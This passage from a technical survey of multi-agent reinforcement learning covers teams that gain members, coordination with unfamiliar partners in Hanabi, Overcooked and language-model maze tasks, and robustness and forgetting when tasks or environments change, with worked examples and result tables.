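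The agents also learned which kind of teammate to create. In a version of Level-Based Foraging, the team started with one agent of level 1 and one of level 2, and new agents had the same level as their parent. Collecting the hardest food required a combined level of 5. The most efficient solution is for the level-2 agent to spawn once, and independent PPO, MAPPO and VDN all found it. In another task, a gate on the way to the goal was sometimes closed, and a lone agent could not cross the puddles on the other route. The agents learned to create a partner only when the gate was closed.

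These teams had at most ten members, and they could grow but not shrink. The newcomers also came from the same training as their parents.

### A large group arrives partway through

Wu and colleagues tested newcomers on a much larger scale, using their mean-field method. The agents try to avoid crowded places, so they should end up spread evenly over the map. The policy takes as input the share of the population in each cell. This input is the same size for 500 agents as for 3,000, so new agents can join without changing it.

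The test began with 500 agents, and a second group joined partway through an episode. The population still ended up evenly spread when 200 agents joined, but not when 2,500 did. The group of 200 changed the distribution much less because it made up 29% of the resulting population, compared with 83% for the group of 2,500.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the large group had too little time left to spread out. Episodes last 30 steps, and opposite corners of the 11-by-11 grid are 20 moves apart, so a group that arrives in one corner after step 10 can't reach the opposite corner in time under any policy. Second, the policy had trained only on populations that started in one area and gradually spread out, never on a crowd that appeared when the other agents were already dispersed.

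The test doesn't separate the two causes. A longer episode would address the lack of time but not the gap in training, which Wu and colleagues suggest closing by including arrivals in the training episodes. But more varied training may need a larger network. When they raised the number of starting distributions from 5 to 30, their usual network with two layers of 64 units had trouble converging, so they switched to layers of 256.

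## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners

Suppose four robots from another supplier join a fleet of 36. They worked very well in their old warehouse, where every robot kept left in the aisles, but this fleet keeps right, so the newcomers meet the others head-on. Keeping left is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if partners share it. Training rewards a team for any convention its members share, so agents trained in different teams can learn different conventions, and a skilled newcomer can still ruin a team's performance.

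The four newcomers are a tenth of the new fleet, but in 18% of the possible pairs, the two robots now follow different rules. Each newcomer has the wrong rule for 92% of the robots it could meet.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Agents that learn by playing with each other (self-play) soon solve the game. If they happen to match on lever 4, for example, the reward makes both more likely to pull it again, and eventually they always do.

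A second pair, trained separately, may settle on lever 7. Each pair scores 1, but a player from the first pair scores 0 with a player from the second. If pairs settle on levers at random, mixed pairs score 0.1 on average.

Researchers measure this with a cross-play matrix, which *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) defines as follows. They train several pairs separately, and the entry in row i and column j is the score when the first player of pair i plays with the second player of pair j. This is the matrix for five pairs that settled on levers 2, 4, 4, 7 and 9:

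| | A (lever 2) | B (lever 4) | C (lever 4) | D (lever 7) | E (lever 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries give an average self-play score of 1. The other 20 entries contain two ones, so the average cross-play score is 0.1 and the gap is 0.9. The problem can't be detected from the training scores alone.

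### Hanabi and Overcooked

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and ranks, and the team scores up to 25 points for playing cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of an arbitrary convention in which a player hints "blue" to make the partner play its leftmost card. A partner who doesn't know the convention would take the hint as information about colour.

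The other classic test is Overcooked, where two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that agents trained by self-play cooperated badly with people there. Both tests now have much better methods. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared older methods with policies that language models write as computer programs. These are average scores in two-player Hanabi:

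| Method | Own training partner | Partner from another run | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Independent PPO with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the human conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
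| Self-play guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Independent PPO shows the typical drop in score with unfamiliar partners, from 24.5 to 15.6. Rewarding agents for playing more randomly during training almost eliminates this drop. Off-Belief Learning also almost eliminates it by making an agent interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had produced them, which discourages private codes.

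But agreement between runs of one method is a weak test. The agents trained with extra randomness cooperated almost perfectly with each other but did worse than plain PPO when paired with bots trained on human games. They had all settled on the same way of playing, which differed from the human one. The last method in the table trains a neural network by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that follows human conventions. It therefore learns a strong strategy without inventing its own conventions.

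Overcooked V2, a newer version of the kitchen game, remained hard for the older methods. These are averages of Chirra and colleagues' figures across six kitchens:

| Method | Own training partner | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

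The negative score means that separately trained self-play agents did worse together than if they had delivered nothing. The language model had up to two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. The finished program chose every move without further calls to the model. Each run started afresh with a differently worded prompt, but all runs shared what the model had already learned. That common background may help them choose the same conventions, as it does for people. The programs' cooperation doesn't seem to come from simply recalling the benchmark, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also worked together in two new ones. Programs by different language models cooperated better than separate runs of the best earlier method did.

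### Who adapts to whom

After two sets of agents meet, it matters which of them can still change.

When a newcomer can adapt but the team can't, the problem is called ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines it as cooperating on the fly with other agents without prior coordination, such as joint training or an agreed protocol. For example, a robot that nearly collides with another in an aisle can switch sides afterward, so the other robot doesn't have to adapt.

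If the newcomers can't change, the team has to adapt. The 36 robots could keep right when they meet each other and left when they meet one of the four newcomers, provided they can tell newcomers from teammates.

If an agent and its unfamiliar partner both keep learning, each faces a non-stationary environment, as in any pair of learners. For example, two robots that both switch sides after every near-collision never choose compatible sides, because they switch at the same time. If each instead switches with probability one half, they choose compatible sides after two attempts on average.

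In zero-shot coordination, neither agent can update its policy after they meet, though each can still use its memory to adjust its moves during a game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues also assume that the partner's designer was preparing for strangers, so both designers can look for a training method that leads separate teams to compatible choices.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other-Play trains an agent with a partner whose view of the game has been relabelled at random:

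$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\big(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\big)\right].$$

$J$ is the team's expected return, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged. Suppose one of the ten levers now gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. Self-play always settles on a lever worth 1, so mixed pairs score 1/9, or about 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each agent in every episode. A pair that tries to agree on "lever 4" now scores about 0.11 during training too, so both agents learn to pull the lever worth 0.9, the only one they can both identify. They score 0.1 less than in self-play but can coordinate with any partner trained in the same way. In Hanabi, shuffling the colours similarly breaks the code in which "blue" means "play your leftmost card".

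Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and some conventions don't come from symmetries. Hanabi players can signal a playable card by its rank or by its colour, but ranks and colours aren't interchangeable. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play usually leads to signalling by rank. Shuffling colours doesn't prepare such an agent for a partner that signals by colour. Other-Play also can't help if all ten levers give a reward of 1, since nothing distinguishes them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this case by letting agents see what their partner is attending to, so that both can choose the same thing.

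Agents that have never played together sometimes do best by avoiding conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. The convention "light on means cat" would earn 10 points if Bob knew it, but the opposite convention would work just as well. Strangers can't tell which one their partner is using, so they should remove the wall and earn 5 points.

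The models often signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Mixed pairs scored well below 5. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, so general ability didn't guarantee good coordination. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned more, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all the models the same short statement of coordination principles led them to choose the safe option consistently.

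These failures are consistent with the good results in Overcooked. Hayler and colleagues' models acted directly or wrote a program in a single attempt, whereas Chirra and colleagues let newer models test and revise their programs. Chirra and colleagues found that revision was essential for consistently high scores with unfamiliar partners.

### Training with well-chosen partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that one of them resembles the unfamiliar partner it will meet. Fictitious Co-Play uses a set of separately trained partners, but it scored low in Overcooked V2, so a varied set may not be enough. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training with more diverse partners often fails to prepare an agent for new ones.

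Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, choose partners by regret, the gap between the score that the best possible teammate would achieve with a partner and the score that the current agent achieves with it:

| Partner | Best possible teammate | Current agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the same side as the agent | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Keeps to the other side | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Always blocks the aisle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
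| Works with its own training partner, blocks the aisle for others | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Regret correctly gives no priority to the robot that always blocks the aisle, since no teammate could do better with it. But regret is highest for the last partner, even though the agent has nothing to learn from a robot that blocks it whatever the agent does.

One remedy is to add a bonus for competence, so that the training process looks for a partner that maximises

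$$\text{regret} + \lambda \times \text{score with its best teammate}.$$

The score with the best teammate is then at least $\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}R_{\min}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the best score any partner allows and $R_{\min}$ is the worst score the current agent can get. If these are 10 and 0, setting $\lambda$ to 4 guarantees a score of at least 8. The last partner in the table still passes this test, because it works well with its own training partner. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence starting from situations that arise during play, including those the partner reaches with the current agent. Once the robot has blocked the aisle, even the best teammate scores 0, so blocking lowers the partner's rating.

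Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent stays fixed while a new partner learns to be competent but hard for this agent to work with.
2. The new partner joins a store of earlier ones, and the agent trains with partners drawn at random from the store.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues compared partners trained on plain regret with ROTATE's partners in a small game where either agent can end the episode with a penalty. The partners trained on plain regret almost always ended it in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's almost never did. ROTATE also had the highest average score on five of six foraging and cooking tasks, each tested with 9 to 13 unseen partners. The most cooperative training partners weren't always the most useful, and in one cooking task a moderate competence bonus led to the best scores with unseen partners.

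*JaxAHT* (2026) compared ad hoc teamwork methods with equal computing budgets and found that none was consistently best across tasks. No method can solve every case. For example, if two agents must pick up different objects at the same moment, and some partners always take the first while others always take the second, no single opening move suits both kinds of partner, so the agent needs time to observe its partner.

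### Recognising a partner

Suppose cautious robots brake at 80% of crossings and reckless ones at 20%. An agent sees a new robot brake at seven crossings out of ten. The probability of that sequence is $0.8^7 \times 0.2^3$ if the robot is cautious and $0.2^7 \times 0.8^3$ if it is reckless, so the sequence is 256 times as likely from a cautious robot. The agent can then speed up, because it expects the new robot to give way.

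*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of inference to recorded data. Its algorithm picks the most likely type for each teammate and estimates how several ready-made policies would perform. It then returns the best policy that meets limits on unwanted behaviour, such as collisions, with a chosen level of confidence. If none qualifies, it returns no policy. The method needs a list of possible types and assumes that teammates behave as they did in the recordings, whatever the new policy does.

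Graph-based policy learning (GPL), which Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2021, handles teammates that come and go. It represents each agent as a node in a graph, infers a description of each teammate from its behaviour, and predicts its next action. As in a coordination graph, the value of a joint action is a sum of terms for single agents and pairs. The learner controls only its own move, so it averages that value over the predicted moves of the others:

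$$\bar{Q}(s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} p(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\, Q(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

At a crossing, a team of two robots earns 1 if exactly one goes, −1 if both go, and 0 if neither does. If one robot goes 80% of the time, the other's expected reward is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ for going and 0.8 for waiting. When each robot is a node in a graph, the same graph neural network can still process the graph after a robot leaves.

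### Keeping old partners in memory

An agent that keeps learning may adapt to its newest partner and lose the ability to work with earlier ones. If it learned to keep right with one fleet and then spends a month with a fleet that keeps left, the rewards it gets with the second fleet can erase the first habit. Lifelong Hanabi, a test that Nekoei and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures this forgetting by training an agent with one partner after another and then testing it with all of them.

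One protection is to store earlier partners and keep training with them, as ROTATE does. After twenty rounds, each earlier partner still takes part in about 5% of the training episodes, but the newest partner gets no more than that, and the store keeps growing. Storing partners also requires access to their policies, which another supplier might not provide.

### Several controlled agents among strangers

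Ad hoc teamwork usually trains one agent, but an operator may control most of a fleet. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which the algorithm controls only some of the agents. At the start of each episode, a random draw decides how many controlled agents take part and which uncontrolled agents fill the other places. The goal is to maximize expected return over these teams.

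Copying a good ad hoc agent isn't enough. In the paper's example, three agents each choose 0 or 1, and they win if the sum is exactly 1. Each uncontrolled agent chooses 1 with a probability of one third:

| Controlled agents | What they do | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One | Anything | 4/9 |
| Two | Both follow the best shared policy, choosing 1 a third of the time | 4/9 |
| Two | One always chooses 0, the other always chooses 1 | 2/3 |

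With one controlled agent, every policy wins equally often, so training doesn't favor any of them. Two controlled agents can win more often by taking different roles, but they never learn to do this if each trains as the only controlled agent.

The POAM method gives each controlled agent a network that encodes the agent's own history as a short vector describing the team. During training, this network learns to predict what the other agents see and do. The policy and critic take the vector as an extra input. The rest of POAM is independent PPO with one shared policy, except that the critic also learns from the uncontrolled agents' experience. The policy learns only from the controlled agents' data, because PPO needs data from its own current policy.

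Wang, Durugkar and colleagues tested POAM in a chase game with three predators and on four StarCraft maps with up to ten allies. The uncontrolled teammates came from teams trained with five standard methods. On three of the five tasks, POAM learned better final policies than the same method without the modelling network. The two methods were about equal on the other two, the StarCraft maps with eight allies against nine enemies and ten against eleven. With teammates from new training runs, both methods scored lower, and POAM's advantage was again smaller on those two maps.

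*PACT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies teams that combine several separately trained groups, such as robots from three suppliers sharing a floor. In its example, the controlled agent should choose 0 when its two partners are of types A and C, and 1 for every other pairing of types A, B and C. An agent trained only with partners of matching types can learn to choose 1 every time, which is wrong for one of the three mixed pairings. PACT learns similar descriptions for agents of the same type, then uses a graph to work out how the types interact. It improved scores with unfamiliar partners by 21% on average, on tasks with up to ten allies.

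### A fair division of the reward

The controlled agents still share one reward, part of which depends on unfamiliar partners. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total by giving each member the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the team could form. Suppose robot 1 alone delivers 4 parcels, robot 2 alone delivers 2, and together they deliver 10. Robot 1 adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6. Robot 2's share is 4.

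Calculating this directly means measuring every possible subteam. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, instead build the conditions that define the Shapley value into POAM's learning rule:

- Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Each agent learns from its own reward, $R_i = R - \sum_{j \ne i}\left(V_j(s) - \gamma V_j(s')\right)$, where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s learned value. An added penalty pushes the individual values to sum to the team's value.
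- Symmetry requires equal contributors to get equal shares. Agents of the same type use the same network, so the same history gives the same value.
- Additivity requires the shares from a combination of games to be the same combination of the shares from each game. The method applies this to returns calculated over one step, two steps and so on, and trains each agent's value towards their weighted average.

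The bracketed term is the part of the current reward that agent $j$'s value accounts for. If the team earns 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and agent $j$'s value falls from 0.8 to 0.5, that value accounts for $0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ of the reward, and the first agent learns from the remaining 0.65.

The weakest step is the link between additivity and team size. The method uses one return length for each possible subteam, so a team of n agents needs $2^n - 1$ lengths. Three agents need 7 and five need 31, and these worked well. But ten agents would need 1,023 lengths and forty about a trillion, while the StarCraft episodes last at most 150 steps. For the larger teams, the researchers use the episode length. Nothing in the task ties a two-step return to a particular pair of robots, so the good results may only mean that these lengths suit small teams.

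Shapley Machine beat POAM on three of the five tasks and only matched it with eight and ten allies. The paper reports that the method doesn't work well in large teams. One possible reason is that each agent's reward contains the errors in all the other agents' value estimates.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by testing it without the efficiency condition, which makes the values add up. The full method handled teammates from new training runs better than POAM did, except on the map with ten allies. With teammates from training methods new to the agents, the version without efficiency did about as well as the full method or better in most cases. The efficiency condition may therefore tie the agents too closely to the kinds of teammate they trained with.

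### Language models that have never worked together

Language models have an advantage over the lever players because they can discuss a convention before using it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 models did this. Two agents each received a copy of a six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. Their score was the share of the distance to the goal that they covered along a valid path.

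Most models solved at least part of the maze when one agent had both copies of it, but almost all did worse when two instances of the same model had to cooperate. One failure came from mismatched conventions. The first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order.

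Pairs of different models generally did no better than two copies of the stronger one, and the order of speaking mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. o3 proposed a coordinate system and said where the start was when it spoke first, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it replied. Two weak models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, did worse together than either did with a copy of itself.

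One opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of two copies of a weaker model, even though o3 then left the conversation. Bringing o3 in later helped less. This suggests that much of the difficulty was agreeing on how to describe the maze. All these models are from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Larger mixed teams

Most of this evidence comes from pairs of agents, and the tests of n-agent ad hoc teamwork use at most ten agents. The mixed team in the warehouse study that trained robots alongside an adversary also had ten robots. Nobody has shown how a fleet of forty robots behaves as the number of unfamiliar robots rises from one to twenty.

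Mixed teams also become much harder to test as they grow. If agents can come from five suppliers, there are 15 possible supplier mixes for a pair, 1,001 for a team of ten and 135,751 for a team of forty. Researchers could test a sample of these mixes, but the sample may miss the few that jam an aisle.

It is also unclear whether modelling every partner remains useful as teams grow. POAM's network has to predict the observations and actions of all the other agents, which would be 39 robots in a fleet of forty, from a history that may include only a few of them. The advantages of POAM and Shapley Machine shrink on the larger StarCraft maps, which fits this concern, but those maps also differ in their units and enemies. An experiment that added agents while keeping the task and the share of unfamiliar partners fixed would separate the effect of team size from these differences.

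## Changes in the task or the surroundings

A team can fail even when every partner is familiar. Suppose the operator keeps the same forty robots but changes the map by moving the shelves, the goal by asking for urgent parcels first, or the dynamics by laying a smoother floor on which robots take longer to brake. The set of tasks can also change while the robots work. Whether the fleet copes depends partly on what adaptation the operator allows, as Hu and colleagues stress, and partly on what the robots learned before the change.

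### Memorising a scenario

Suppose every training shift starts with the robots in the same places and the same list of orders. Robot 3 could learn to drive forward six cells, turn left and lift the shelf without using its view. If nothing in the warehouse happens by chance, a fixed list of moves for each robot can be an optimal solution, because the same moves lead to the same states every shift. The robots would look well coordinated, but their fixed moves would stop working if a shelf moved.

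*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that SMAC, the original StarCraft benchmark, often allowed this. Policies trained with MAPPO that observed only the agent's index number and the time step did as well as ordinary ones on several maps. They still won many battles on the map with 27 units, which supplies much of the evidence on larger teams. Such policies failed to learn to play well on only four maps. Three of those are the hard maps on which independent PPO beat MAPPO, so that comparison was at least made on maps where observations matter.

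SMACv2 draws the unit types and starting positions at random for each battle. Policies that received no observations failed on all its maps, so a good score shows that agents respond to what they observe. But training and testing use the same probabilities for these draws, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents could handle a different range of battles.

More recent benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained independent PPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with and without memory. Memory improved the results in only 16, including all 12 StarCraft-style maps but none of the 16 Overcooked kitchens. They also measured whether one agent's private information helped predict another's actions. It did in two thirds of the maps modelled on SMAC and the same share of those modelled on SMACv2, so the redesign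 may not have made agents depend more on what their teammates know. These results reflect what two algorithms learned, and a stronger one might use memory where these did not.

A policy that ignores its observations is at least robust to noise in them. When the same researchers added noise to the observations in two particle tasks, performance dropped more in the task where the agents' actions depended more on what they observed. A team can therefore pass a noise test because its agents make little use of their observations, which would be a serious weakness if the walls moved.

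### Why a team can be more fragile than one agent

Suppose robot 3 always reaches a crossing at step 12 and robot 5 at step 14. A new shelf forces robot 3 to take a two-step detour. If robot 3 worked alone, it would only arrive two steps late, but now both robots reach the crossing at step 14. Robot 5's aisle looks the same as before and its policy hasn't changed, but entering the crossing at step 14 is now a mistake. If robot 5 brakes, the robot behind it may be late for the next crossing.

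Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, isolated this effect in a game for four agents. At each step, every agent picks an action and predicts what the others will pick, and the team earns a reward for correct predictions. Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97, while agents with neither scored 8.94 to 9.23 because they had settled on actions that were easy to predict. When the researchers replaced two of the agents with ones that followed fixed rules, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every version, including those that could observe their neighbours' last moves.

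The researchers changed the partners directly, but a moved shelf or a slippery floor can also change what a teammate does. They then trained new agents alongside two agents that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle, while agents without observations failed. The networks were therefore able to use observations in the original game too, but doing so had little benefit there.

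A team is fragile in this way only where its members depend on each other. If one of forty robots gets stuck in an aisle that no other robot uses, the other thirty-nine keep working, so the fleet is less fragile than a single robot.

### Training on varied scenarios

The obvious remedy is to vary the training scenarios so that no script works in all of them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) trained PPO on one layout and then on two, with the same total amount of experience. Adding the second layout raised the success rate from 34.3% to 57.9%. But a different mix, mostly of layouts with many conflicts, gave only 9.7%, so the choice of layouts matters as well as their number. Each policy came from a single training run, so these figures are tentative.

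Varied training seems to teach individual skills more easily than cooperation. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, tested this on grids crossed by coloured laser beams. A beam kills any agent of another colour, but an agent of the same colour can stand in the beam and block it so that the others can pass. All agents must reach an exit. The researchers used a logic solver to check whether a layout can be solved without any such help. They then trained five algorithms on 1 to 500 layouts and tested them on new ones:

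| New layouts | Share of agents that reach an exit | Share of episodes in which the whole team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable without help | 31% after training on 1 layout, 81% after 500 | up to 79% |
| Help required | at most 29% | at most 0.4% |

Random generation produces few of the harder layouts, in which agents must help each other. Of 100,000 random layouts with three agents, 98% were solvable but only 8% required help, so agents that train on random layouts mostly practise finding their way without help.

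The agents may never have learned to cooperate, so the near-zero success rate doesn't prove that cooperation fails to transfer. Each exit earns a reward, but blocking a beam earns none by itself. In a second experiment, on layouts that require particular patterns of help, the teams succeeded in only 332 of 15.75 million evaluations.

Transfer works better when each robot mainly has to reach its own goal without blocking others. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) ran one trained policy, without retraining, on three large maps with more obstacles. The policy completed more tasks per step than every other method in the comparison.

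### Giving agents a description of the task

If the goal changes but the map doesn't, the agents may only need to know the new goal. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) describes each agent's task as a deterministic finite automaton, a small flowchart that also records progress. The task "reach token 6, then token 8" has three states: nothing reached, token 6 reached, and both reached in order.

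At every step, the algorithm updates the flowcharts and removes the parts that no longer matter. After the agent reaches token 6, its task is just "reach token 8". Every agent receives a numerical code for its own remaining task and for everyone else's, so it doesn't have to remember its progress and can tell when a teammate needs help. In the experiments, some doors open only while an agent stands on a button. An agent with no task of its own learned to press the button so that its teammate could take a shorter route.

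The team earns its main reward only when every agent has finished. Each agent also gets a bonus for finishing its own task, designed so that it doesn't change which team policy is best. No version learned well without the bonus.

The agents trained on flowcharts with up to five states and were then tested on flowcharts with up to ten. With four agents, the success rate on tasks that involve visiting tokens in order fell from 75% to 48%. Two agents in a similar layout had a 68% success rate on the longer tasks. The agents could see the whole state of the environment, and the flowcharts could refer only to a fixed list of events. A warehouse team trained this way could follow a new sequence of familiar steps, but would need more training if a customer's request involved an event that isn't on the list.

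### PLATO and a changing list of tasks

PLATO, the method from Saleh Abadi and colleagues that summarises a changing team by four statistics, also accepts a changing list of tasks. A policy with one output per task has the same problem as a network with one input per robot, because a new task has no output. PLATO instead scores whichever tasks exist at the moment:

1. It receives one row of features for each agent that is present and one for each current task.
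2. It turns the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the agents' rows into a query $q$.
3. It turns each task's row into a key $k_x$, using the same small network for every task, and adds one more key for staying idle.
4. It scores each option, $u_x = v^{\top}\tanh(W_K k_x + W_q q)$, where $v$, $W_K$ and $W_q$ are learned weights, and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax.

Suppose an agent scores task A at 1.5, task B at 0.5 and staying idle at 0. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. If task C appears with a score of 2, its probability is 51%, and the others fall to 31%, 11% and 7%. A is still 2.7 times as likely as B, because a new task doesn't affect the scores of existing ones.

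One weakness is that agents observing the same team compute the same query, so two agents with identical views of the tasks have identical preferences and may choose the same task. In a variant analysed in the paper's appendix, each agent uses its own features as a query to weigh its teammates, which would let their preferences differ.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested PLATO on simulated wildfires. Firefighters at fixed positions choose a fire within range or stay idle, and leave temporarily when they run out of suppressant. Putting out a fire of size $s$ earns $2^s$, and letting it burn out costs the same. These are average returns, with three firefighters on the smaller grid and six on the larger:

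| Grid | How fires appear | PLATO | Best other learned method | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | at random | 112.8 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| 3×3 | at random and by spreading | 80.5 | 47.2 | 37.4 |
| 4×4 | at random | 228.8 | 128.6 | 161.2 |
| 4×4 | at random and by spreading | 149.4 | 74.4 | 80.6 |

PLATO clearly outperformed the rival methods, but they were not very strong. On both grids, when fires appeared only at random, the fixed rule of fighting the weakest fire beat every learned method except PLATO.

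The results on unfamiliar grids were mixed. Three firefighters trained on a 3×3 grid did better on a 5×5 grid with PLATO than with any rival method in all the settings where fires or firefighters came and went. But when the researchers trained on a 2×3 grid and tested on a 4×4 grid, with fires both spreading and appearing at random, PLATO scored 13.7, the lowest of the four learned methods, while the best scored 48.7. A version of PLATO with memory scored 38.0.

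PLATO can process any number of tasks, but that doesn't ensure it chooses well among them. Each training run used one grid, and every episode began with the same arrangement of fires, so the policy had little variety to learn from. All the tests on unfamiliar grids used a team of three agents, so they don't show what happens when the grid and the team both grow.

### Training for the worst case

Robust training uses the same standard as the robust learning theory described earlier, the worst return over a set of environments:

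$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, P).$$

$J$ is the team's expected return, $P$ is a possible set of rules for how the warehouse behaves, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the versions the designer wants to guard against. Suppose the robots can drive close together or far apart, and the floor may become slippery:

| | Parcels on a dry floor | Parcels on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | 100 | 40 |
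| Far apart | 85 | 75 |

Robust training leads to the wider spacing, because its worst result is 75 parcels rather than 40. However, the wider spacing delivers 15 fewer parcels on every dry shift. On average, it delivers more only if the floor is slippery in more than 30% of shifts.

A large team has too many possible cases to check them all. If each of forty robots can have normal or worn brakes, there are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about a trillion. Practical methods therefore train an adversary to find harmful cases. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies adversarial training to StarCraft battles and Level-Based Foraging. In the earlier warehouse study, an adversary controlled one robot at a time, and this training protected the team against a badly behaved teammate. It gives no particular protection against a moved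 shelf, because that change wasn't in the set of changes used in training.

### Continued training and forgetting

If the operator can keep training the robots, they can learn the new floor plan, but they may forget the old one. Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures forgetting in teams. The team learns one task after another, mostly in Overcooked kitchens with randomly generated layouts, and can't return to earlier tasks.

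If the team scores $s_i^*$ on task $i$ just after learning it and $s_i(t)$ at a later time $t$, the drop is

$$d_i(t) = 1 - \frac{s_i(t)}{s_i^*},$$

or 0 if the score has risen. A fall from 1.6 to 0.4 gives a drop of 0.75. The forgetting score averages these drops over the rest of training and over all tasks except the last, with more weight on losses that come soon after the team has learned a task. The team's own score is the number of soups it delivers, divided by what a single cook could deliver with perfect play.

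These are results for independent PPO combined with several ways of protecting old skills:

| Method | Protection for old tasks | Score, easy kitchens | Forgetting, easy | Score, hard kitchens | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| AGEM | adjusts updates that conflict with stored experience | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Online EWC | penalises changes to weights that mattered before | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
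| PackNet | freezes some of the weights after each task | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 |

Protecting a network against forgetting makes new tasks harder to learn. Online EWC learned them more slowly than a network starting from scratch. AGEM learned easy kitchens slightly faster than a network starting from scratch, but forgot far more than Online EWC.

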